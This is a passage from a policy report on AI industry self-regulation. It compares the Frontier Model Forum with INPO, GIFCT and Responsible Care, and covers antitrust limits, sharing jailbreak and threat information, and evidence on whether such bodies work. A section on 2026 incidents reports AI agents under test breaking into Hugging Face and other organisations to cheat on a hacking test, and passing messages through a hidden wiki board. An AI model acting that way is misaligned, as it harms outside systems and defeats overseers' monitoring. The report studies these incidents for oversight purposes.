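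The next step would have been to bring the six chief executives together and ask each whether their company would keep the promise Anthropic was dropping. If they had all agreed, Anthropic's argument about competitors would have been much weaker. If one had refused, the others would at least have known which company objected. Finally, the body could have written to Anthropic's board, which approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

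Even so, this might not have changed the outcome. The most serious competitors outside the Forum, xAI and the Chinese developers, would not have been at the meeting, and Anthropic could have cited them in its defense. The body would also have lacked a regulator like the one behind INPO. The US government can act against a model, as it did when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 later in 2026, but it has no settled process for taking an industry body's findings into account.

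The Forum could also easily have punished the wrong company. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, and its promises were specific enough for outsiders to notice when they changed. A body that punished members only for breaking their own promises would give every company a reason to make vague ones. INPO avoids this by judging all nuclear plants against the same standards.

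In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent bodies could enforce quality through voluntary mechanisms until governments act. It has also promised outside reviews of its own risk reports in some cases. It does not want reviewers who rely on AI companies for all of their income and standing. The Forum depends on members' fees and would have trouble meeting that condition, though so would INPO.

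### The limits of antitrust law

Some forms of pressure would be legally dangerous for the Forum's members. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually refuse to do business with a rival, but if several agree to refuse, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The rival can sue for three times its losses.

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wires to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange. It gave him no explanation and no hearing. Silver sued, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Under federal law, the exchange was supposed to discipline its members. The Court held that this role protected the exchange from antitrust claims only as far as necessary to make the law work, and that punishing a competitor without a hearing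 was not necessary.

An agreement among competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, on the ground that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not overrule it. An agreement among AI developers to hold back any model that failed a safety test would differ from a ban on price competition, and a court might well accept it. But it would keep products off the market, as a cartel does, so the companies could still face antitrust risk.

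Expulsion is less risky. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to rule that a buying cooperative had automatically violated antitrust law by expelling a member, since the cooperative did not seem to control anything that shops needed to compete. The Forum could probably expel a company on similar grounds, because xAI competes well without belonging to it. But expulsion is not much of a punishment if it leaves the company free to compete as before.

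Antitrust law does not explain well why the Forum has no inspections or ratings. Visiting a member, rating it confidentially and writing to its board do not involve refusing to deal with anyone. Inspectors from rival companies could learn a member's prices or release dates, which would be a problem, but the Forum could use its own staff or outside specialists and restrict what they pass on.

### How a statute removes the limit

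FINRA can punish brokers on behalf of their competitors because Congress has given it that job and put the SEC in charge of it. As Thomas explains, the SEC approves FINRA's important rules and has 60 days to reverse minor changes, which can take effect at once. A broker facing a fine or a ban can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Harold Silver had none of these protections. They also make it reasonable to exempt FINRA from much of antitrust law, because a public agency can stop large brokers from using the rules against small ones.

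Thomas applies the same arrangement to an AI model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Under his proposal, the developer would have to send the Forum the results of further tests before releasing the model. If it released the model without finishing them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court. The agency would also make the final decisions on rules and penalties, because the Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private companies.

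Congress has converted a voluntary industry body into an enforcement body before. American electricity companies wrote voluntary reliability standards for decades, through a council they had founded after a blackout in 1965. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made such standards compulsory, backed by fines and supervised by the federal energy regulator. *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, proposes building a similar enforcement body on the Forum and the companies' existing commitments. CEPA expects AI developers to prefer the present arrangement, though they might eventually accept self-regulation as the lesser evil.

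### The case for a body without sanctions

The Forum arguably works better without any of this. Its members need to tell one another about attacks that succeeded and models that proved more dangerous than expected. If the Forum could fine them, their lawyers would want to read every warning before it went out, and some warnings would arrive late or not at all. Peach Bottom offers some support for this view, because a company that feared INPO's judgement tried to keep its investigation records from INPO.

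Companies may also join more readily when membership carries little risk. Simpson and colleagues argue that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing AI. A body that includes six of the leading developers can at least spread a good method quickly, but the method could reach fewer developers if the threat of a fine drove some of them away.

An industry body can also have too much power. Devanney, a critic who wants nuclear power to be cheaper, describes INPO as a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, which don't want new competitors. In his view it is obsessed with paperwork and has no reason to weigh the cost of safety against its benefits. His complaint is more about how INPO treats newcomers and costs than about whether it makes reactors safer. But it is relevant to AI, where the companies that would write the rules already dominate the market and a start-up could not easily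 tell a safety rule from one meant to keep competitors out.

These arguments are stronger against fines than against checking. INPO rates its members and still receives their reports of mishaps, so companies can speak openly to a body that also judges them, at least when they have accepted that as a condition of membership. A body can also be more lenient about mistakes that members report than about those they conceal. Having no sanctions also carries risks, as Responsible Care's early results suggest.

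The Forum could begin checking its members without fines or new legal powers. Anthropic has already promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. The Forum could ask all six members to do the same, and publish the names of those that did.

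## What do members tell each other and outsiders?

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed on a channel for warning each other about new ways around a model's safeguards. A company that discovers one could fix its own model and keep quiet, even though its rivals' models may have the same weakness. The Forum says the channel works, but it has published so little about what members share through it that outsiders mostly can't verify this.

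### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after spending about a year on the scope and the legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. All six members signed. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, or openings for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from;
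- threats to models, meaning who may be trying to steal or tamper with them, and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make a biological weapon, break into networks or act autonomously in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The Forum had already tried it with information that was easier to share. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. That was useful, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little, since they were publishing the findings anyway.

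The agreement also limits what a company may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) listed nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a weakness in a rival's model may check its own model for it, but may not mention it in a sales pitch.

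In a February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads between people.

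Members have also used the Forum to counter companies that copy their models. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information on how to prevent this copying, known as adversarial distillation. This is the clearest sign from outside the Forum that members talk to one another about threats.

The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with governments. In May it was still working on both. Including xAI or Mistral would be valuable, because an attacker can use a jailbreak on a model whose developer hasn't heard about it.

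### What outsiders can't see

The Forum has not published how many warnings members send, how quickly they send them, or which companies send most of them. The February update would be true whether six companies had exchanged hundreds of jailbreaks within hours of finding them or a dozen after a month. In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it didn't describe any.

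It is also unclear whether members tell each other anything unflattering. Warning rivals about a thief or someone copying models is easy, because every member is a target and the warning embarrasses no one. Sharing a jailbreak is a little harder, since it reveals that someone beat the member's safeguards. Admitting to competitors that a member's own model broke out of a test is harder still. The agreement covers such incidents, because its capabilities of concern include autonomy and hacking, but nearly all the exchanges the Forum has described publicly are about attackers and how to stop them.

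OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Forum, along with academics and government agencies, among the sources of feedback the company may use in deciding which dangers are severe. That gives the Forum some influence over a member's policy, but outsiders can't learn from the document what advice the Forum gave or whether OpenAI took it.

Outsiders also have trouble reporting flaws to developers. An article in AI Frontiers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the article, runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers and knows people at most of the others. Even so, his organisation finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Researchers without those contacts would presumably have more trouble.

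### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. In its May brief, the Forum tried to distinguish them from each other and from incident response. The differences affect what people can fairly expect of the Forum.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ideally before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
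| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority, usually because it must | The affected company, with outside specialists and sometimes agencies |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| The Forum's part | Runs a channel for members | None | No operational role, though members may use warnings to prepare |

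Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet. Incident response is the work its developer's engineers do to disconnect it and look for damage. Incident reporting is notifying a regulator, if the law requires it. Information sharing is telling other developers what weakness the model used, so that they can fix the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum does only the last of these. In slides for a federal workshop two days after the brief, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Three of the Forum's founders want a second body, and the plans for it include rules for such reporting.

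In the brief, the Forum argues that near misses and other minor events belong in voluntary channels, because a duty to report everything would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It also warns that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so can create a legal duty to report them. This argument is convenient for companies that would prefer not to report, but it is a sensible concern that lawyers in any industry would recognise.

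The nuclear industry's experience suggests that mandatory reporting to a regulator can coexist with voluntary sharing among peers. American plants must report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some within hours, and they still send INPO a great deal that the law doesn't require.

### How nuclear plants learn from one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They worked out the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was not damaged because it was running at only 9 percent of full power.

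Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood how badly this could have ended. In February 1978 one of them wrote a memo urging the company to give its customers clearer instructions about the pumps. The memo stalled inside the company, so customers weren't warned. Thirteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, but this reactor was near full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

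INPO and the industry's safety analysis centre set up a programme in 1980 to catch such warnings. Plants send in reports of equipment failures and human errors, including many that caused no harm. INPO's analysts pick out the events that could have been serious or that keep recurring, work out the causes, and tell every plant what to fix. On later visits, inspectors check whether each plant has made the fixes, and the result can affect its rating. Four days after the tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, INPO instructed American plants to check their equipment for handling floods, fires and long power cuts.

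Someone at Babcock & Wilcox had already seen the danger, but the company needed somebody outside its own hierarchy who would read about the Davis-Besse event, recognise its importance and have the standing to tell everyone else. Under the programme, INPO's analysts do this job, and they can also spot a pattern that no single plant has noticed. Under the Forum's agreement, a member has to notice a problem, decide that it matters and choose to share it.

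A plant that gets good warnings can still be poorly maintained. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant, found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had warned plants about that type of corrosion in 1988.

An AI version would also have to decide what to collect. An unplanned reactor shutdown is easy to define and rare enough for a person to study each one. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by models, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The Forum's small staff could read only a small fraction of them. Software might do most of the reading, since OpenAI found that its automated monitors were very good at flagging the relevant activity when it ran them after the fact.

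### How platforms share terrorist content

GIFCT, the industry body that combats terrorist content online, works more like the Frontier Model Forum than INPO does. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, short codes that identify images, videos and documents. If YouTube finds a recruitment video for a terrorist group, it can add the video's hash and a label to the database. Microsoft can then check new uploads against the hash without receiving the video. If one matches, Microsoft applies its own rules and may leave the video up, for instance because the clip is part of a news report.

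GIFCT's database held about 300,000 distinct hashes in 2020 and roughly 2.1 million by the end of 2022. The 2022 hashes covered some 370,000 separate items, since one item can have several hashes. More than 30 companies now belong to GIFCT, from Meta and Microsoft to much smaller services such as the text-sharing site JustPaste.it. Every year GIFCT publishes the size of the database and a breakdown by type of content, and it expects members to publish regular reports of their own. Outsiders can therefore see roughly what the companies are sharing without seeing the material itself.

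The database became an emergency tool after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Users kept editing the video to defeat the fingerprints, and Facebook alone added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the database. GIFCT then created a protocol for responding to such attacks, under which members alert one another and share fingerprints within hours. It activated the protocol in May 2022 after a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York. A copy of the video on Streamable still drew more than 3 million views, because fingerprints only help if a platform checks for them and acts quickly.

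The four founding companies ran GIFCT themselves at first. Under pressure after Christchurch, they announced in 2019 that it would become an independent organisation with its own staff. Member companies still control its board, but an advisory committee includes governments, among them those of Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States, as well as international bodies, academics and campaigners. The committee can't overrule the board, but through it people outside the industry hear about problems and can complain publicly. The Forum's missing advisory board might have served the same purpose.

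Membership has been a source of trouble for GIFCT. X (formerly Twitter), one of its four founders, reportedly gave up its board seat in 2024 but remained a member. Wired reported the same year that GIFCT had turned down TikTok, one of the world's largest video platforms. Keeping TikTok out may have reassured members who worried about its Chinese ownership, but it also left a great many videos outside GIFCT's system.

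Civil liberties groups have criticised GIFCT for sharing too much with too little scrutiny. In a 2020 letter, Human Rights Watch and other organisations told its new director that outsiders could not audit the database. If one company wrongly labels footage of a war crime as propaganda, several others may delete it, and the person who filmed it won't know why. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels". The early database also concentrated on groups under United Nations sanctions, mostly Islamist ones, and so missed much far-right material. GIFCT later commissioned a human rights assessment and widened its categories.

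These criticisms apply less to the Forum, because sharing a jailbreak doesn't get anyone's video deleted. But a shared list of forbidden biology questions could have a similar effect. If six companies block the same question because one of them judged it dangerous, a virologist with a legitimate reason to ask it has few other places to go.

GIFCT's members share evidence of what terrorists did, while INPO's members share evidence of their own mistakes. The Forum's known exchanges look more like GIFCT's. The events of 2026 tested whether the Forum's members would also share evidence of their own mistakes.

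### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and data, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and they were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. In the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases of models under test entering or using outside systems without permission.

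| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July, after related activity inside OpenAI from May | A team saw early signs in late May; the company made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki to pass messages | May to June | Some weeks before it confirmed the case | Early September |
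| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July | 30 July |

OpenAI was slow to understand what it had seen. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also received an alert on 27 June. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The late-May observation was handled much like the Babcock & Wilcox memo.

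Anthropic did not notice its incidents until it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). It made them public nine days after OpenAI's admission. The affected organisations had not noticed either, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* reports that Meta learned of an incident of its own from a testing partner.

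In the German wiki case, by contrast, OpenAI knew of the incident weeks before confirming it on 5 September, according to Euronews (2026). Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. The New York legislator Alex Bores then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies conceded their incidents went further than they had first said.

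No known public record shows that any member used the Forum's channel to warn the others about any of this. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face, and in later updates it named the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. It did not mention the Forum in any of these or in its longer account in August. The channel is confidential, so the members may have talked privately. But the Forum and OpenAI would both have had good reason to mention a warning that helped another company, so their silence is some evidence that no important warning went out early.

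Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, had mistakenly given Anthropic's models access to the internet. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website during a test by Irregular, in circumstances that closely resembled the Anthropic case, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. A body that collected test failures from all six members could have noticed that two of them had similar problems with the same supplier, and warned the other four to check their arrangements.

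The Forum could not have passed on what its members hadn't recognised, though. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and OpenAI's own leaders didn't connect the signs they had. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that every case took at least several days to detect and some took months. Better monitoring inside the companies had to come first. OpenAI's late-May observation is the strongest case against the channel, because a member had information within the agreement's scope. Earlier that month, the Forum had recommended that members voluntarily share just this sort of early, ambiguous sign.

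OpenAI eventually told the public a great deal. At a security conference in early August, it described how the agents had exchanged notes on a hidden message board throughout May and June (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Three weeks later it published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. INPO has never routinely given the public anything comparable. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose such behaviour, and OpenAI released six reports at the same time. The policy was OpenAI's own and did not bind the other five members.

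Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed what a company should disclose. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* listed disclosure standards among the open questions. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The Forum could draft a common definition without new powers, much as it did for jailbreaks.

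### Secrecy and candour

Confidentiality makes people more willing to admit mistakes. A plant manager who expects to read about an error in the newspaper may leave out the details other plants most need. INPO has therefore kept its event analyses confidential, and an attempt to make them public led to an important court case.

INPO voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the commission would not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to most government records. The commission refused and the group sued. In 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled seven to four for the commission. It held that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company gave voluntarily if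 the company would not normally make it public. The majority reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering such information.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that the rule left no independent check on whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable. Under the rule, an industry could make its safety reports legally secret largely by always having treated them as secret.

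The public lost less from this ruling than it might have, because the law also requires nuclear plants to report significant events to the regulator, which publishes those reports. Outsiders can read what went wrong at a plant but not INPO's analysis of it, while the regulator can read both. The Forum's channel has no known counterpart to either arrangement. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to report some critical safety incidents to the state but exempts those reports from public-records requests.

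The Forum could more easily copy a compromise used in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes identifying details and puts the accounts in a public, searchable database. The Forum would find it harder to disguise who sent a report, because it has only six members and people in the industry could often guess. To make guessing harder, it could wait a year before publishing and combine several cases into one description.

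### What competitors may lawfully tell each other

The Forum's members also worry about antitrust law. In his June testimony, Meserole asked for clearer rules on what companies may tell each other, especially about adversarial distillation. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to the government.

The antitrust risk is clearest when members share information about a capability of concern. Suppose one developer tells another that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in common software, and that it will hold the model back for two months while it builds safeguards. The second developer now knows about a danger it should test for, and also that it has two months before a strong competing product appears. If it delays its own model too, a customer might accuse both companies of agreeing to restrict supply.

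The Forum reduces this risk by limiting what members discuss and how they may use what they hear, and by bringing together the technical teams that work on each problem. In the example, the first developer could describe the capability and how to test for it, but leave out the release date. Most warnings about jailbreaks would be even easier to share, because they contain nothing about prices or plans.

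The law is also more favorable to such exchanges than the request might suggest. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging certain technical details of threats. But the act wasn't written for jailbreaks that extract advice on biological weapons, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A cautious company lawyer in 2026 could therefore reasonably ask for more legal certainty.

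Two rulings already answer much of Meserole's question as it applies to public disclosure. The 1992 ruling protected information that companies volunteer, and in 2019 the Supreme Court read the same exemption broadly enough to cover commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer that briefs an agency on those terms has fairly strong protection against public disclosure.

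None of these laws explains why the Forum publishes so little about the channel itself. It could publish a yearly count of warnings and the typical time between discovering a problem and sharing it without revealing prices, release dates or exploitable flaws.

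## Do such bodies change what firms do?

The best evidence on whether joining an industry body changes a company's conduct comes from American chemical factories. Since 1987 they have had to report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. Economists who compared members with non-members found no sign that the programme reduced members' pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. Nuclear plants and video game shops improved much more, but federal agencies were monitoring both.

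### What Responsible Care achieved

In the 1990s every member of the American chemical manufacturers' association had to adopt the Responsible Care program. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

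King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories. A big factory usually releases more than a small one, and making artificial fibres is much dirtier than bottling industrial gases, so raw totals would have been misleading. King and Lenox adjusted them in four steps:

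1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that a company must report. The limit is one pound for the most dangerous substances and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counted 5,000 times as much.
2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a factory of a given size would normally release. The formula was a + b × size + c × size², where size is based on the number of employees and the data determine a, b and c.
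3. They subtracted this expected figure from the factory's actual releases. A positive result meant that the factory was dirtier than others of its size and type.
4. They averaged the results for all of a company's factories, giving larger ones more weight.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted heavily for their size and industry, were large or well known, or made little besides chemicals. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

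Total toxic releases, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the industry's progress sped up after 1990 only among non-members. Members' emissions also fell substantially, which could easily have led someone who looked only at them to credit the programme. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also considered the possibility that members had reported their early releases more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

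### How a weak firm can hide

Suppose a company has old, leaking equipment that would be expensive to replace. On its own, it can answer critics only by pointing to what it has done. If it joins a programme alongside the industry's best firms, it can display the same logo and cite the same codes. After an accident, its lawyers can argue that it followed accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection, because the firms with the most to hide benefit most from joining. Once inside, a firm that nobody checks also has less reason to spend money on improvements.

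Joining to hide poor performance only works while outsiders can't see how each member performs. King and Lenox could see this, at least for emissions, and they found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Dirty companies also had an honest reason to belong, since they had the most to learn from other members. The study therefore shows that dirty companies were disproportionately likely to join, but not that they joined to hide their performance.

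### Allowing for the choice to join

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. Those that join because their pollution is hard to reduce will improve slowly whatever the programme does, while the programme will get credit for work that others join already planning to do.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft gave the example of Dow Chemical. If New Jersey regulators press Dow to clean up a plant there, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow is then more likely to join, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself make the Louisiana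 plant cleaner. For companies with a single plant, the economists used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled about three and a half years of that decline.

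The method assumes that plants within a company don't affect one another. If Dow copied a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was, and if Dow moved its dirtiest production there, the programme would look worse. The results were also milder in the draft, which covered fewer plants. There, membership made no difference on average in most of the calculations and raised air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent in some. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

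In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favorable result for safety. They looked at accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

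A company has more reason of its own to prevent explosions than to reduce legal emissions. An explosion injures its workers, stops production and appears on the news, while people downwind bear most of the harm from legal emissions. Codes and shared advice may be enough when a company already wants the result.

### When outside auditors arrived

By 2002, laws covered three quarters of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988, so members could no longer claim to be doing much more than the law required. The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013 draft) describes the process. Certification began in 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audits, and they had to renew every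 three years. The auditors visited headquarters and factories to check that the company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

To test whether the audits helped, the economists compared the change in members' releases with the change in non-members' releases. Suppose members' average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 80 after certification, while non-members' fell from 70 to 50 over the same years. Both groups would have improved by 20 tonnes, so the audits would have made no difference.

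In the published version of their study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

Neither result proves that the audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a real improvement can be hard to detect, and some companies may have started preparing in 2002, which would make the comparison less clear. Still, a likely explanation is that the auditors checked procedures and left the results to the companies. There is some evidence against this explanation. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard that also concerns management systems, and Vidovic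 and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut their pollution more than others did.

King was more optimistic about Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that his work with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise, and that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The certification studies give little support to the first claim. The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 facilities and that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 percent since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so it can't settle whether the programme achieved its promise.

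Even so, weak performers were more likely than others to belong, at least in the 1990s, and none of the studies found that membership or certification reduced pollution. The programme probably prevented some accidents before 2002, though the auditors did not noticeably add to that. For AI, this is a reason to care whether auditors test a developer's models or only confirm that the developer has a procedure for testing them.

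### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear plants have a far better record. In 1980 the median reactor shut down automatically 7.3 times in about a year of operation, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). In 2000 the median was zero for the third year running. Such emergency shutdowns put great stress on equipment, and the safety systems could fail each time. The institute's earlier *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) shows that accident rates among workers fell by nearly 80 percent between 1980 and 1997. At the most common type of reactor, workers' total radiation exposure fell by 70 percent.

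The institute is the industry's lobby, but academic work supports the general picture. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) analysed 5,349 periods of operation, each from a start-up to the next shutdown, at 47 plants. The average period rose from 26 days in 1976–79 to 53 days in 1986–91. The paper also estimated the daily risk of an unplanned shutdown, allowing for the time since the last major maintenance. Most of the fall in risk came after 1985, mainly at the plants that had been worst before the accident. Part of the improvement at those plants may only reflect bad luck in the earlier period, but luck would not make the whole industry improve.

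INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator, the NRC. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC became stricter during the same years. It ordered changes to control rooms and training, inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports. In the late 1980s it kept several plants, including Peach Bottom, shut for years. INPO was also growing, and had more than 400 employees by 1985. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, and both organisations had pushed for better training. David and colleagues say the improvements followed efforts led by the NRC.

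INPO began developing common performance indicators with the utilities in 1980. It later complained to the NRC that the regulator was using such indicators to compare plants and put pressure on their owners. A manager who reduced emergency shutdowns could therefore have been trying to please either INPO or the NRC.

There is separate evidence that strict regulation improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors by how long the government took to review their operating licence applications. Reactors whose reviews took 10 percent longer had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events once running. These reactors may have differed in other ways, but the relationship held after the study controlled for many such differences.

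Electricity markets also changed. From the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which lost sales whenever a plant stopped. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at these plants compared with those that were not sold. Hausman's summary for the LSE (2014) listed fewer malfunctions and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure to radiation. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in such research, and found that the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect on emergency shutdowns. Most of the fall in shutdowns came before the sales, so the new owners can't have caused it.

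INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because it warned early about Peach Bottom and spread lessons between plants. But it has always worked alongside a strict regulator, so nobody can say how well it would have done without one.

### Teenagers and adult-rated games

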